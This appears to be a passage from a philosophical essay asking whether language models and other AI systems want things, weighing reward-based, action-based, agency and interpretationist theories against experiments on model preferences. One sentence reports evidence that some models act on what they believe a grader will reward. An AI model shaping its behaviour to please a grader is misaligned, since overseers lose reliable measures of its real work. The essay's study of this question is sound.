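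Zhou and Ackerman say that other preferences or situations might give different results, and they did not test the most advanced models. They also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, though the results for task performance were mixed or null. Since giving advice and refusing requests are actions, it would be too strong to say that stated preferences never affect behaviour.

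In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred what models want from their choices, as economists do with people, rather than from their stated preferences. In one game, a model offers another player a share of a pot of money. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Most of the ten models offered close to half when they played the game themselves, and the size of the pot made no real difference.

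This apparent preference for fairness depended heavily on the wording. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% when asked to take the part of a player described in the third person, and about 1% when asked to advise that player. Offers from two Llama 4 models fell to zero when the same choice appeared as a currency trade. A detailed persona made a large difference only to Gemma 3. The researchers could also push some models towards fairness or self-interest by adding a pattern to their activations.

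In a second experiment, the models received a daily payment while they decided whether to accept a permanent job at a given wage or wait for a better offer. The lowest wage a model accepts shows how much it values future income, which the researchers expressed as a discount factor. Most models' averages were between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, a model would value \$100 in ten days at only about \$11 today, making it far less patient than people usually are. Wording affected these results too. Mistral Small 3.1 had an estimated discount factor of about 0.18 when the offers were for a financial asset and 0.64 when they were for a job.

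Cook and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Nothing – at least not in the way humans do", although they think it is useful to study the models as if they had preferences. People's generosity in such games also depends on the setting, so some sensitivity to wording is compatible with having desires. But if a model stops offering equal shares as soon as the division is described as a currency trade, it is hard to say that it wanted equal shares. It may have recognised a famous experiment and given the usual answer. Some models mentioned the academic literature when explaining their offers.

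On the action-based theory, there is weak evidence that these models want the outcomes they say they prefer. There is better evidence that some models act on what they believe a grader will reward, since changing those beliefs changed their behaviour.

### Wanting as a cause of learning

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder instead connect desire to learning. On their reward theory, to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. Suppose Juan is learning to dance and his partner smiles when he takes a good step. If the smile makes his brain more likely to produce that step again, the smile is a reward, and Juan wants it or something it stands for, such as approval. Radioman is not a problem for this theory, because his habit alone doesn't show that he treats a working radio as a reward.

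As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory, a creature wants something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. The classifier doesn't do this, since it doesn't need to represent being correct. The game agent is a much better candidate, because it observes the score that drives its learning. If we count the learning algorithm as part of the agent, then on this theory the agent wants points.

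A language model with fixed parameters is a problem for the theory that desire is what drives reward learning. If the theory is right, the model seems to stop wanting things when its training ends.

A defender could reply that people don't lose their desires when they fall asleep. Philosophers call a desire that is inactive at the moment a standing desire. According to Schroeder, having one means being organised so that thinking of the desired thing, or perceiving it, would help produce a learning signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb that is connected to a switch but turned off. However, a released language model usually has no such connection. Neither reading about passing tests nor passing them changes its parameters, so it is more like someone whose reward system has been removed than someone who is asleep.

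Suppose a company runs two copies of a model with identical parameters, one for customers and one in a new round of training. Given the same prompt and random numbers, both would write the same program. Yet the reward theory oddly implies that only the second copy might want the program to work. If its training stopped, it would lose any such desire without any change to the network.

It isn't clear that the desire belonged to the model even during training. A dog's trainer decides when to give it a biscuit, but the dog's own brain makes the biscuit rewarding. For a language model, the developers supply both the grader and the software that adjusts the network according to the grader's scores. If the network never represents the result of the tests, its own representations aren't driving the learning. In that case, at most the larger system of network, grader and training software wants the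 tests to pass. The developers could then change what this system wants by replacing the grader, before the network has changed.

Getting its reward from outside doesn't settle whether a network wants anything. Singh and colleagues treated the brain systems that produce an animal's rewards as part of the learner's environment, and we still say that the animal wants food. But those systems stay with the animal for life and respond to its own senses and bodily needs, while a grader can score many different models in a day and then be deleted.

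Some models may contain part of a reward system. In the earlier example, the two-button network's memory of recent payments took the place of a change in parameters. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) similarly argues that a language model with fixed parameters can change its beliefs within a conversation, because it can learn from examples in its prompt. If the model also treated some results in a conversation as rewards and became more likely to repeat whatever led to them, it would meet the reward theory's condition until the conversation ended. Learning from examples doesn't show that a model does this. When a coding model sees a test fail and tries something else, it may be learning from reward, or it may just be working out what the user's request requires.

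The reward theory also has trouble accounting for what people want. Pober describes Homer, who loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. As an adult he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Marge is disgusted by the thought of eating frogs' legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. On the reward theory, it seems that Marge had wanted frogs' legs all along and Homer hadn't wanted the chocolate bar. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Marge wanted a certain kind of taste and didn't know that frogs' legs had it. But this still doesn't match what most of us would say she and Homer wanted.

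Pober's main objection is that a desire is supposed to make someone act, but the brain registers a reward only when it arrives, after the action is over. Pober therefore identifies desire with the reward system's expectation that something will be rewarding. Homer expected the chocolate to be rewarding, so he wanted it. Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected this idea because an expectation can be true or false, while a desire can only be satisfied or unsatisfied.

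The revised theory is easier to apply to a fixed model, at least at first. AlphaZero's value head still predicts wins after training ends, and the value neurons that Xu and colleagues reported still carry information about whether a language model will answer correctly. But Pober also requires that signs of the desired thing can trigger learning. A model with fixed parameters might have the expectation without the learning, and so meet only half of the definition.

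A more basic objection is that the reward theory leaves out most of what we ordinarily mean by desire. It implies that a creature that learned in the right way could want sunny days even if sunshine never pleased it, clouds never bothered it, and it would do nothing to bring sunshine about. Schroeder accepts this because he thinks scientists should discover what desire is, as chemists discovered what water is. That argument works only if the reward system really underlies our desires. It is also an uncertain guide to machines, in which developers can completely separate learning from action.

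### Agents with the right history

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) avoids the fixed-parameter problem by looking at how a system came to behave as it does. He argues that reinforcement learning produces agents, meaning systems that have goals and perform actions, and that supervised learning doesn't.

Butlin starts with a theory by Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Something in its visual system responds to red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when this happens because the pellets taste good. According to Dretske, the pecking is an action because the bird learned to produce it in response to an internal state that indicates red pellets. Butlin objects that by this standard, image classifiers are agents too. AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, has patterns of activity that indicate pandas, and it learned during training to answer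 "panda" when those patterns occur.

Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how an output contributes to later success. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training compares each answer only with the correct label. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action changes the situation the system faces next. Suppose a game agent can pick up a coin worth 0.2 or open a door to a room with a prize worth 1. Opening the door earns nothing by itself, but with a discount factor of 0.9, its estimated value rises towards 0.9 after the agent has found the prize several times, and the agent learns to choose the door over the coin.

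Systems like this have goals in Butlin's sense, because we can explain what they do by how it contributes to reward over a whole episode. This remains true after training ends, since the same history still explains their behaviour. If engineers recorded everything the game agent does and used supervised learning to train a second network to copy it, the copy might behave in exactly the same way. But Butlin says the copy wouldn't be an agent, because its own training only matched outputs to examples.

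Butlin applies this to language models that have only learned to predict text and concludes that they are not agents. When people use such a model, each word it writes becomes part of its next input. But in training, the next word always came from an existing document, so the model couldn't learn to write one word for the sake of a later one.

Butlin mentions that developers also train some language models with reinforcement learning, but he doesn't say whether this makes them agents. There is a fairly good case that it does. When a model writes a whole answer and gets one score, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and training reinforces early words that lead to good endings. This resembles Monte Carlo control, a simple method that Butlin counts as enough for agency even though it records only the total reward that follows each action. Someone could object that the whole answer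 is a single action. The model would then be like a gambler choosing between slot machines, and Butlin says that systems that solve such problems are generally not agents, because their choices don't change the situation.

This objection doesn't apply to a coding model that runs programs during training. Opening a file earns no reward, but it reveals an error that the model can fix. If training taught the model to open the file because this tends to lead to a working program, opening it is an action in Butlin's sense. The same model may have learned grammar entirely from predicting text, in which case its grammatical habits would not be actions. Butlin thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as the first kind of learning explains more of what it does, so a language model could be partly an agent.

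The copying argument matters in practice because developers often train one language model on the outputs of another. If a coding model learned everything it does in this way, it would not be an agent under Butlin's theory, even if it found and fixed bugs as persistently as the original. The theory therefore helps explain why a system behaves as it does, but someone predicting what the copy will do next would be unwise to treat it as less purposeful than the original.

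### Is predicting the next word a goal?

Richard Sutton said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token is not a substantive goal for a language model, because it isn't about changing the world. The tokens arrive, he said, and predicting them correctly doesn't influence them.

This is a reasonable description of pretraining, and it fits Butlin's argument well. Predicting the next word of a document doesn't change the document, just as forecasting the weather doesn't change the weather. But many language models have since trained on tasks in which their outputs do change what happens, such as editing a program until it works. Sutton's point doesn't apply to that part of their training.

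Pretraining a model on prediction also doesn't mean that it only predicts. Millière and Buckner (2026) call this inference the "redescription fallacy" in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. It leaves out later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Similarly, saying that a bird building a nest is leaving descendants doesn't fully describe what the bird is doing.

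Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. Knowing some physics, for example, helps to predict the next line of a physics textbook. This is a good reply to people who say that language models can't represent anything, but it is less useful against Sutton. A model might represent what a character in a novel wants, to predict what the character will say, without wanting the same thing itself.

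Sutton's claim is also in some tension with his own view of goals. He has suggested that a system has a goal whenever treating it as having one helps an observer to understand it. By that standard, many coding models have goals, because a user who assumes that the model is trying to fix a bug will predict its next steps much better than one who assumes only that it is producing likely words. Sutton's claim is more convincing when applied to the training objective than to every system that the objective produces.

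### Wanting as an interpretation

Sutton's view of goals is close to interpretationism, which is associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires are the best way to explain it. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, given its beliefs. It doesn't matter what mechanism produces the behaviour, or whether the system's parameters are fixed.

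We gain nothing by saying that the classifier wants to label pictures correctly, because this wouldn't help us predict its mistakes and the classifier does only one thing with each picture. The game agent may start by moving at random, and no desire would explain its behaviour then. Once it has learned to play well, we can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and asking which moves would help. The language model falls somewhere in between. It behaves in complex ways, but it may seem to want different things in different conversations.

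Goldstein and Levinstein think a full psychology requires both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for the representations. In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Probes on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The model did equally well on games that began with an opening move left out of its training.

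They are much less confident about dispositions to act. They think the way language models behave in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires produce, but they call the evidence inconclusive. The choice experiments support this caution. Mistral Small 3.1 gave away nearly half the pot as a player but recommended giving away almost nothing as an adviser, and any interpretation of the model would have to explain the difference. It is probably closer to the truth to say that it wants to play whatever part the prompt gives it, but that tells us little about whether it cares about fairness.

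Butlin's work suggests a stricter standard for wanting something than representing a goal or behaving as if one had it. He says his account of goals isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed action in animals differs from habit. He also mentions the view that part of a desire's function is to combine with beliefs to motivate action. A representation of a goal may not do this. For example, a coding model has to represent what the user is trying to achieve, and a chess program may represent its opponent's plan, but neither has to want the result.

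By this standard, an internal state counts as a desire only if it leads to different actions when the model's beliefs change. Suppose researchers found a pattern in a coding model's activations that seemed to represent a wish for working software. They could convince the model that a library was broken and see whether it avoided the library, then remove the pattern and see whether it stopped avoiding it. The experiments on Sokoban networks did something like the second step, since changing the network's planned route changed where it went. They didn't show that the same goal would lead to different actions when the network's beliefs changed.

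This standard is close to the one used by Goldstein and Levinstein, since both require representations that affect action. The difference matters most for a model that behaves consistently but does so through many unrelated habits. An interpretationist could say that the model has desires if they best explain its behaviour. Someone who thinks that a desire performs a particular function inside the system would want to find the part that performs it.

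### Can logic alone produce a want?

The biologist Daniel McShea argued in *Machine wanting* (2013) that some machines could never want anything. He says that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not propositions, so they can't be the conclusion of a purely logical argument. If we know that there is tea in the kitchen and that tea is refreshing, we can deduce where to find something refreshing, but we can't deduce a wish to drink it.

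McShea thinks all goal-directed systems have a similar physical structure, in which a small thing moves inside a larger field that directs it. For a bacterium swimming towards sugar, the field is the sugar around it. McShea suggests human wants work in a similar way, with some kind of neural field directing the mechanism that produces behaviour. He allows that a computer might simulate this arrangement, but suspects it works better when the small thing is physically inside the field, which might require new hardware.

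The argument from logic is not a strong objection to neural networks wanting things, because they are physical systems and don't derive conclusions from premises. A list of facts about brain cells doesn't logically imply a desire for tea either, but people still want tea. McShea's claim about structure is more interesting, because we can ask what would serve as the field in a neural network.

During training, the loss might serve as the field. It directs the parameters from outside, and training can still progress when individual steps go the wrong way. But the loss stops directing the parameters when training ends, which would bring back the fixed-parameter problem. In a model with fixed parameters, the field would have to last through a task and influence each step without determining it. The pattern that Cook and colleagues added to their models' activations worked roughly like this, since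 it shifted offers towards fairness or self-interest but left the exact offer open. The researchers supplied that direction, though. To find a want of the model's own, one would have to find a similar influence that nobody had added and show that it brought the model back to the same aim after something had pushed it off course.
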